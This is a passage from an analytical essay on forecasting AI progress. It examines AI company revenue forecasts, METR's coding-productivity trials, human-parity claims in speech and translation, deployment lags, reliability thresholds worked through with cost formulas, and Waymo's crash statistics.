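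Forecasts by people in the industry missed by more. In an anonymous survey at the Cerebral Valley AI conference in late 2025, the median forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $30 billion. Altman had said that OpenAI would finish 2025 at $20 billion, so the median implied growth of only 50%. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* presented this as a sign of cooling enthusiasm. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was already a third higher than the median forecast.

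Extending the past trend predicted revenue better than asking insiders did. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each company's revenue and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. Anthropic was already ahead by the end of July, with a reported $65 billion. That was far more than Anthropic itself had planned for, which was growth of fourfold or less. The trend line was about right for OpenAI but too low for Anthropic.

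You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which do programming tasks largely on their own, became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to set off a burst of spending. They compare this with ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's revenue reportedly rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, then slowed to threefold growth a year. The timing fits their explanation, though several models and products improved over the same months.

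The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat exaggerates growth because the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share. Anthropic's part of the total rose from 30% at the start of the year to 62% in August, so more of the total now comes from the company that records more revenue for the same sale.

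Anthropic's run rate is also far above its actual revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If it earns a quarter of $81 billion in the last three months, its revenue for the calendar year will be

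33.2 + 20.3 = $53.5 billion,

about a third below the run rate.

Growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but it rose only 25% between July and October, from $65 billion to $81 billion. A forecast that extends the first quarter's growth into 2027 could easily be too high.

### METR's trials of coding tools

Experts overestimated how much time AI would save experienced programmers, although most people underestimated how much customers would spend on it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 16 programmers recruited to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

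Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most of them used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working times. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR measured the change in completion time as

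(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

A negative result would mean that AI saved time.

| Source | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The economists expected tasks to take 0.61 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long. This error, a factor of 1.95, is about as large as the one in the AI Digest revenue forecast but in the opposite direction. The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up. Although they misjudged how AI would affect their times, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, as their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual ones.

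Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers already knew the code very well, and they were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was not written down. The tools were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

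The trial provides little evidence about beginners or new projects, and its confidence interval, from +2% to +39%, nearly includes zero. But the setting doesn't excuse the experts' forecasts, because METR had told them about the projects and the participants and offered to pay them more for accurate answers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many tasks were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. AI would probably have helped these people and tasks most, so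 the true reduction was probably larger.

An outside reanalysis supports that view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis has no data on the tasks that programmers held back. But it suggests that programmers had some idea by then of where AI would help, so including those tasks would probably have raised the average speed-up.

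If the 18% saving is about right, by late 2025 the returning programmers had come close to the 24% they had expected at the start of the first trial. Their forecast would then have been less than a year early, a short delay compared with those for self-driving cars.

People's own reports of the benefit are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times as much. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Both figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could check the public work of two of them,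 and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The same respondents predicted that by March 2027 AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5. That forecast will be hard to score if the only evidence is another survey.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026.

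METR reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work. AI's true share is well above that, because the figure leaves out other companies' tools and any AI-written code that people saved under their own names. Commits also vary in size. Even so, for the total to reach 90%, the uncounted AI-written code would have had to be more than twenty times the amount credited to Claude Code.

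Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. That claim is much narrower because it covers only some of the firms quickest to adopt the tools. The forecast was too high for programming in general. It is also a poor guide to how much useful work AI is doing, since more code does not necessarily mean more finished software.

### Spending and time saved

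Forecasters underestimated how many early users ChatGPT would have and how much revenue AI companies would earn in both 2025 and 2026. They overestimated public concern and how much time early coding tools would save experienced programmers. Their predictions of when AI would write nearly all code were too early. Most benchmark forecasts were close or too low, and OpenAI was too optimistic about how quickly it would reach a billion users.

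Customers spent much more than expected on coding tools, even though such tools slowed programmers down in METR's first trial. This is partly because the trial tested the tools of early 2025, whereas spending on coding agents surged after better ones appeared at the end of the year. Customers may also value things other than speed. Some programmers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor.

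Epoch AI suggests, based on the revenue figures, that AI is becoming useful faster than even people who expect rapid progress had predicted. That conclusion is doubtful for 2025, because companies record revenue whether or not the product saves their customers time, and many customers may still have been trying out the tools. It is more convincing for 2026, because customers had had more time to judge the tools and were spending several times as much on them.

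## From matching humans on a test to commercial use

Customers were already paying for AI coding tools when METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Forecasts often assume the opposite order, in which a system first matches people on a test and customers adopt it afterwards. The first event is benchmark parity, the point at which a system scores as well as a stated human baseline on a fixed test. The deployment lag is the time from then until a stated level of commercial use:

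deployment lag = date of the stated level of use − date of benchmark parity.

The lag between matching humans on a test and commercial use depends on how both dates are defined. Parity comes sooner if the test is easy or the people taking it are hurried, and a product goes on sale long before most of its potential customers use it. The lag is negative if commercial use comes before parity. Because the lag varies, forecasters can't simply add a usual lag to the estimated date of parity, even though benchmark scores are fairly predictable.

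| Case | Benchmark parity | Commercial use | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing phone conversations | October 2016 by Microsoft's human baseline; not yet reached in March 2017 by IBM's | On sale by 2020, with errors in at least one word in six on call-centre recordings | At most 4 years from Microsoft's date |
| Translating Chinese news into English | March 2018, disputed | Millions of people were already using machine translation | Negative |
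| Medical diagnosis | Differs from one condition to another | Widespread use | Often 3 to 5 years, by one estimate |
| Software engineering | 2025, on a test of machine-learning research problems | Enthusiasts were using coding assistants daily by January 2023 | About −2 to −3 years |

### Two human baselines for speech

Microsoft's claim about phone conversations is a good example of how much the human baseline matters. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used a standard set of recorded calls with two parts. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, which makes them harder to follow. The usual measure is the word error rate:

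(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript.

Microsoft got a human score by adding the recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of a transcription firm it already used. One person typed out each segment and a second corrected the transcript. Both worked from the same short segments that the software was given.

Researchers at IBM thought the resulting human error rate looked high, because an older, widely quoted estimate was 4%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes how a different firm picked three transcribers with good records, taught them the test's conventions and had a fourth person check their work.

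| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Human baseline, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Human baseline, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's system beat Microsoft's human baseline on both parts of the test, but Saon and colleagues concluded that it had not reached human parity and called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

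In Microsoft's reply, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) pointed out that IBM had taken its human baseline from whichever transcriber did best on the test, after some 12 to 18 listening passes by the whole team. More people and more discussion would lower the human error rate further, so researchers have to decide how much human effort makes a fair comparison. The choice of transcriber mattered on Switchboard, where IBM's three transcribers had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6% after checking, so its system, at 5.5%, had already matched one of them. It didn't matter on CallHome, where even the worst of the three, at 7.8%, did better than the system. Part of that advantage may have come from hearing whole conversations, which Microsoft's transcribers could not do.

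Saon and colleagues also noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the data used to train such systems. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four. Their system made more errors on those speakers (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had no training data to draw on. The four were probably harder to understand, though four is a very small sample.

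Microsoft's baseline is more useful to a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service, because it measures the work the company would otherwise buy. IBM's is a better guide to what careful people can do. Parity came earlier on an easier test. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that in 2015 a system called Deep Speech 2 made fewer errors than crowdsourced transcribers on newspaper articles and audiobooks read aloud. Speech recognition therefore reached parity in 2015, 2016 or some time after March 2017, depending on the test and the transcribers.

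None of these tests used the recordings that businesses most wanted to transcribe. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, ran three leading commercial systems on 50 real call-centre conversations and found error rates between 16.5% and 19.2%. Even on Switchboard, the products got 10% to 12% of words wrong, about twice the best published rate. The researchers gave them five-minute stretches of audio, whereas published results usually come from recordings already cut into segments. The products also had to handle any subject, while research systems could be trained on conversations like those in the test.

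Szymański and colleagues could not release the recordings or name the products, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. Their results show that the benchmark was much easier than the job, but the paper gives no human error rate for the same calls, so we can't tell how far the products were from human performance.

By then speech recognition was already widely used in phones and home assistants, where people speak in short, simple commands. These are easier to recognise than a conversation between two people, which the systems still handled poorly. A single figure for the lag between matching humans on a test and commercial use would mean little if it covered both uses.

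### Use before parity

Microsoft made a second parity claim, about translation, in March 2018. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that the company's system matched professional translators on a standard set of news stories and clearly beat amateurs recruited online. As with speech, the date of parity depends on which people the system is compared with.

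Other researchers disputed the claim at a conference in Brussels that October. One objection was that the judges had rated sentences one at a time, which hides mistakes that only show up across a whole article, such as a name translated in two different ways. The argument continued in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020). The second paper examined claims made at a 2019 competition.

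Machine translation was in commercial use while experts still disagreed about whether it matched human translators. Hassan and colleagues wrote that millions of people were using it. Most people who want the gist of a foreign web page would never hire a professional, so without a rough machine translation they would have none.

Coding assistants also came into use early. *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2023) surveyed 410 programmers in January 2023. Of the 306 who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, 46% used it at least daily. The median user wrote 30.5% of their code with its help. Yet an earlier study of Copilot found that programmers accepted only 23% to 29% of its suggestions in three common programming languages.

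A tool can still be useful when people reject about three in four of its suggestions, if they can spot a bad one at a glance. In the survey, 74% of users often checked the output with a quick look. Most wanted help with small things, such as typing less (86%) or remembering syntax without a web search (68%), and they had most success with repetitive code and simple logic. The assistant didn't need to match a programmer's ability, because the programmer still decided what to build and put the pieces together.

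AI matched programmers later, and again only on some tests. On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems in the AI Digest survey, the best AI score passed that of a strong human solution during 2025. But machine-learning research is a narrow part of software engineering, and AI agents still did worse than people when both had eight hours. A stricter test would put parity later and make the lag from parity to commercial use more negative.

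People tend to start using an AI system before it matches human performance if they can easily reject bad output or would otherwise go without the service. Neither condition holds for a driverless taxi, because the passenger can't undo a bad turn and could have hired a human driver.

### The International AI Safety Report's estimates

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of AI by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. The report adds that medical systems that match clinicians' accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training before they are widely deployed.

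The two figures are not comparable, because the software figure counts from a product's release and the medical figure counts from parity with humans in a research setting. Only the medical figure is a deployment lag. Measured from parity, medicine is slower than software by more than the few years between the two figures, because coding assistants were in commercial use before they reached parity.

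The first figure, one to four years, may well be right, but the survey by Liang and colleagues cited for it is weak support. They questioned programmers only once, so their results can't show how many years adoption took. They also invited only people who had followed or copied online projects connected with AI coding tools, and about 4% replied. Liang and colleagues warn that their sample largely represents enthusiasts.

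For the medical figure, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Goldfarb and Teodoridis on why health care was slow to adopt AI, published by Brookings, an American research institute. Any evidence in it predates the wide use of chatbots. Doctors have since adopted AI quickly. PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of US physicians had used AI tools in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Most of that use was for administration or low-risk support. A three-to-five-year lag for diagnosis is compatible with much faster adoption for paperwork, so a forecast about "AI in medicine" needs to specify the task.

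### What tests leave out

Choosing which task to do is often a large part of a job, as it is for radiologists, but a test begins after someone has made that choice.

Tests also tend to supply all the information needed and nothing else. In Szymański and colleagues' recordings, the systems did worst on calls about bookings and mobile phones, which were full of dates, places and product names. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which an irrelevant detail in a maths problem sharply reduced accuracy and a pop-up advertisement on a website derailed an agent's whole task.

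Success is often harder to define at work than on a test. A programming benchmark usually checks whether the code runs correctly. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent produced code that worked but still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' survey, 54% of programmers who did not use AI assistants said an important reason was that the code failed to meet their requirements, which can include speed or readability.

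Most tests also leave out the people who would use the model. A model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person does with its help, according to another study in the same review. The person may trust a wrong answer or overrule a right one.

Task length is the best-studied of these differences, and its effect depends on the kind of work. In 2025 the best systems completed about half of software tasks that took a person two and a half hours, but under a quarter of those that took four. Systems have since become able to handle much longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days.

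Across a wider range of work, the time a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents' success on freelance projects did not fall as the time taken by human professionals rose. AI could not do some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as writing down music by ear, but it finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster who expects AI to take over short jobs before long ones will therefore overestimate deployment for some short jobs and underestimate it for some long ones.

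### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, two groups published tests meant to be closer to paid work, with very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which is based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. The paper reports that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work.

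*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers do for clients, including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional produced. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave different results partly because they test different work. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require professional design or video software, which agents were bad at using. GDPval draws its tasks from the occupations that matter most to the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when given more context, and a freelancer has to manage with whatever the client sends. A forecaster might have expected parity within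 months after seeing only GDPval, or after many years if they had seen only the Remote Labor Index.

The index then rose much faster than its first result suggested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against 17.9% for the version before it and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. From October 2025 to November 2026 the best score grew by a factor of

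41.3 ÷ 2.5 = 16.5,

or about four doublings in thirteen months. The score can't go above 100%, so at most one more doubling is possible.

The test setup also contributed, along with better models. For the tests in mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. It let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project. This setup makes the index a less useful measure of the models themselves, but customers buy the model and its tools together, so the combined score is the right one for a deployment forecast.

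A score of 41.3% is also closer to parity than it looks. If two equally good professionals did every project, judges would rate each one's work at least as good as the other's on at least half of the projects, and on more than half if there were ties. Parity on this index is therefore somewhere above 50%, and probably well below 100%. The index doesn't show the exact figure because it compares each result with only one professional's work.

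Who judges the work can matter as much as the human baseline. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with people's overall verdict on older models. The AI judge then badly overrated newer models, giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% where people gave 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and current AI judges are bad at using 3D software. A claim that AI matches humans could therefore easily be premature if it relies on an AI judge.

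### Are lags getting shorter?

According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts expect deployment to speed up as firms see their competitors gain from AI, while others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology is.

The four cases in the first table can't show whether the lag is getting shorter. Two have negative lags, one has only an upper limit, and the last is a general estimate from a 2022 article. Coding assistants, the most recent case, had a negative lag, but so did machine translation years earlier. The type of product explains the differences better than the date does, since the two with negative lags are software whose mistakes do most users little harm, and the slowest is a medical service. A fair test would compare similar products from different years, such as two diagnostic systems that reached parity a decade apart.

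Faster progress could lengthen the lag between parity and adoption. If AI reaches parity two years sooner and customers adopt it one year sooner, the lag grows by a year even though deployment happens earlier. This may happen with freelance work. The best AI score there rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year, and few clients can change how they buy design or video work that quickly.

Forecasters could use the Remote Labor Index to measure the lag between parity with humans and commercial use, setting both thresholds in advance rather than choosing the dates in hindsight. They could require a score of at least 50% for parity, and date commercial use from when clients give AI agents a tenth of the projects they would once have given to freelancers. Agents may score 50% soon, but clients will be slower to hand over work if they still have to check every project to find out which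 half is good enough.

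## How reliable a system must be before people stop checking it

Clients who check every project pay for the checking as well as the AI, so an agent that gets half its projects right may not save them money. The reliability threshold is the success rate above which a system is worth using, given the cost of failures and checking. It can be low if people check the system's work, as it was for coding assistants, but it is often very high if they don't, as it was for driverless taxis.

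### Checked and unchecked use

Suppose a task costs h when a person does it and m when a machine does it. Checking the machine's work costs k, a failure that nobody catches costs c, and the machine succeeds with probability p.

If nobody checks the work, each task costs m plus the expected loss from failures, (1 − p)c. The machine is cheaper than a person when

m + (1 − p)c < h, which means p > 1 − (h − m)/c.

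If a person checks every result and redoes the failures, each task costs m + k + (1 − p)h. That is cheaper than having the person do everything when

m + k + (1 − p)h < h, which means p > (m + k)/h.

Suppose a person can do a task for $20 (h), a system can attempt it for $1 (m), checking the result costs $4 (k), and an uncaught failure costs $10,000 (c). Using the system without checking saves money over using a person if its success rate is above 1 − 19/10,000 = 99.81%, which means fewer than one failure in 526 tasks. If someone checks every result and a person redoes the failed tasks, the system saves money at any success rate above 5/20 = 25%.

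| Success rate | Person alone | Machine, checked | Machine, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 | $21 | $8,001 |
| 90% | $20 | $7 | $1,001 |
| 99.9% | $20 | $5.02 | $11 |
| 99.99% | $20 | $5.00 | $2 |

At a success rate of 90%, the machine saves $13 a task if someone checks it and loses $981 a task if nobody does. At 99.9%, it would be cheaper than a person even without checks, but checking still saves more than it costs. An employer should stop checking only when doing so is cheaper, which happens when the success rate p is above 1 − k/(c − h), or 99.96% in this example.

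Paying a safety driver to watch a self-driving taxi costs about as much as paying a person to drive it. If k equals h, the threshold for checked use is (h + m)/h, which is 105% here. No success rate can exceed 100%, so a taxi with a safety driver never saves money, even if the car makes no mistakes. Companies run such taxis to test and improve them, and save money only after they remove the driver. Remote assistance is a cheaper check because one person can serve dozens of cars.

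A taxi that drives itself well on 99% of trips may save its operator nothing, while an assistant that is right a quarter of the time can be worth buying. Forecasts based only on success rates will therefore overestimate deployment of the taxi, underestimate deployment of the assistant, or both.

### What the illustration leaves out

The figures are invented, and the formulas simplify a great deal, most seriously by assuming that checkers catch every failure. If the checker misses one failure in twenty, the reliability needed for checked use rises from 25% to 97%, because each missed failure still costs $10,000. Checking makes a mediocre system worth using only when its mistakes cost little or are easy to spot.

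The formulas also leave out human error. If a person makes the same $10,000 mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, the true cost of human work is $30 a task, and the threshold for unchecked use falls from 99.81% to 99.71%. Human error matters much more in driving, where people often crash. The formulas leave out setup costs too, and they don't apply to users who would otherwise have gone without the service, such as most readers of machine-translated web pages.

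METR's first trial of coding tools shows how far the lower threshold can move. The programmers accepted just under 44% of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer. If an accepted suggestion counts as a success and time stands in for money, then

m + k + (1 − 0.44)h = 1.19h, so m + k = 0.63h.

Prompting, waiting and checking took 63% of the time the work would have taken without AI, so the tools would have needed a success rate above 63% to save any time. The estimate is crude, since rejecting a suggestion takes less time than redoing a whole task, but a high threshold is plausible for projects this large, where code is slow to check.

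The best agent so far on the Remote Labor Index succeeds on 41.3% of freelance projects. By the same formula, it saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than 41.3% of the freelancer's fee.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks make both thresholds harder to reach. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one bad step spoils the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is

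0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37.

To complete 99.81% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.998% of its steps right, or make one error in about 53,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors tend to cluster in the tasks that are hardest for the system. With an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step task contains one error on average, but the agent could complete 99% of tasks if all the errors fell in the hardest 1%, or none if every task contained exactly one. To calculate how often an agent will finish a task, forecasters need to know how its errors are distributed across tasks as well as its success rate per step.

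An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it before it spoils the result. Multiplying the success rates of the steps therefore often underestimates how reliable an agent is when it can test its own work, as it can with much computer code. The method is more accurate for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, describes turning a demonstration into a product as a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

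If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, progress looks slower and slower from outside. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9, and the next nine adds 0.09. A forecaster who sees a car succeed 90% of the time may think the job is nearly finished, but if the product must be 99.999% reliable, only a fifth of the work is done.

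Karpathy based the claim on his experience and gave no measurements. He thought Tesla had added two or three nines of reliability in his five years there but wasn't sure of the number. At that pace, going from 90% to the 99.81% in the example would take about three to four years. Testing the claim properly would require failure rates at several dates and a record of the work done between them.

Waymo's crash data provide part of this. The latest figures imply about 80 crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles in which an airbag went off in any of the vehicles, and Waymo also gives an earlier count of 34 in 71.1 million miles. The rate per million miles was

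34 ÷ 71.1 = 0.48

up to the earlier count and

(80 − 34) ÷ (271.3 − 71.1) = 0.23

after it. Halving the failure rate is worth about a third of a nine, and it happened while Waymo's driverless mileage nearly quadrupled. But two periods can't show whether the next third will take as much work, and Waymo hasn't published how much this one took. The cars were also driving in a different mix of places by then.

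Crashes are also an imperfect measure of Waymo's software, because other people cause many of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them.

Later nines may be harder to reach because rarer failures give engineers fewer examples to learn from, or easier because a larger fleet encounters those failures sooner. Some rare failures also persist after an attempted fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents came after that date. In November 2026 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, began examining whether the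 fix had worked. The fix may still have helped, since a growing fleet could produce more incidents even at a lower rate.

Patel objected that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's large models already provide. Adapting those models to a new use might then be like taking a working robotaxi to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that the models are more general but said they still make many mistakes, and that a bad error in production software can do as much harm as one on the road. A forecaster can learn little from his account of the nines without knowing how many a model starts with, since a model that starts with more has fewer left to add.

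### Demonstrating that a car is safe enough

A company also has to know its success rate, and a very reliable system fails too rarely for a short test to reveal it. If a system succeeds with probability R each time, its chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that the true rate is at least R, the system needs

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

successes without a failure. Demonstrating a rate of 99.81% with 95% confidence takes about 1,575. Karpathy recalls being given a perfect ride by an early Waymo car in about 2014. By this formula, one perfect ride is enough to show only that at least 5% of such rides would be perfect.

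In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to deaths on the road. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, took the human rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Each mile then counts as a trial with R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and 95% confidence requires

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of getting that far.

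Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes much longer. If the car's true death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to complete the first test and about 500 years to complete the second. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting cars on sale.

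Fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. Waymo was driving 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the spring of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take 54 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement in the reported injury rate would take 161 million miles, a total Waymo has already passed.

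### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates on surface streets with those of local drivers, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
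|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. The human figure for reported injuries is adjusted for crashes that drivers never report to the police, so it is partly an estimate.

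An independent study found a similar reduction in injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for them.

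The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation assumes no deaths. Waymo's total seems to have almost reached that figure, but its cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that a speeding vehicle in San Francisco had hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes the death of a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, that September. The motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle.

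Kalra and Paddock give a version of the formula that allows for failures. With two deaths, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 578 million. This test is too strict for Waymo because it includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, whereas the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles crashed. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

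Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, more than five years before it had driven 271 million miles without a driver. Neither the company nor its regulators waited for statistical proof about deaths. Waymo relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of test. In one study, its researchers simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

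Reliability therefore explains the wait for the first driverless rides better than it explains the slow growth that followed. By 2024, driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the IIHS data, yet Waymo's fleet is still a small fraction of what it planned in 2018. The average crash rate is not holding back expansion, though rare failures may still be.

### Tests of agents' reliability

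Users of an office agent must also decide when to stop checking its work, though its mistakes rarely put lives at risk. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that average accuracy is a poor guide to that decision. They divide reliability into four dimensions.

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
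- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as those against unauthorised changes, and how much harm follows.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times.

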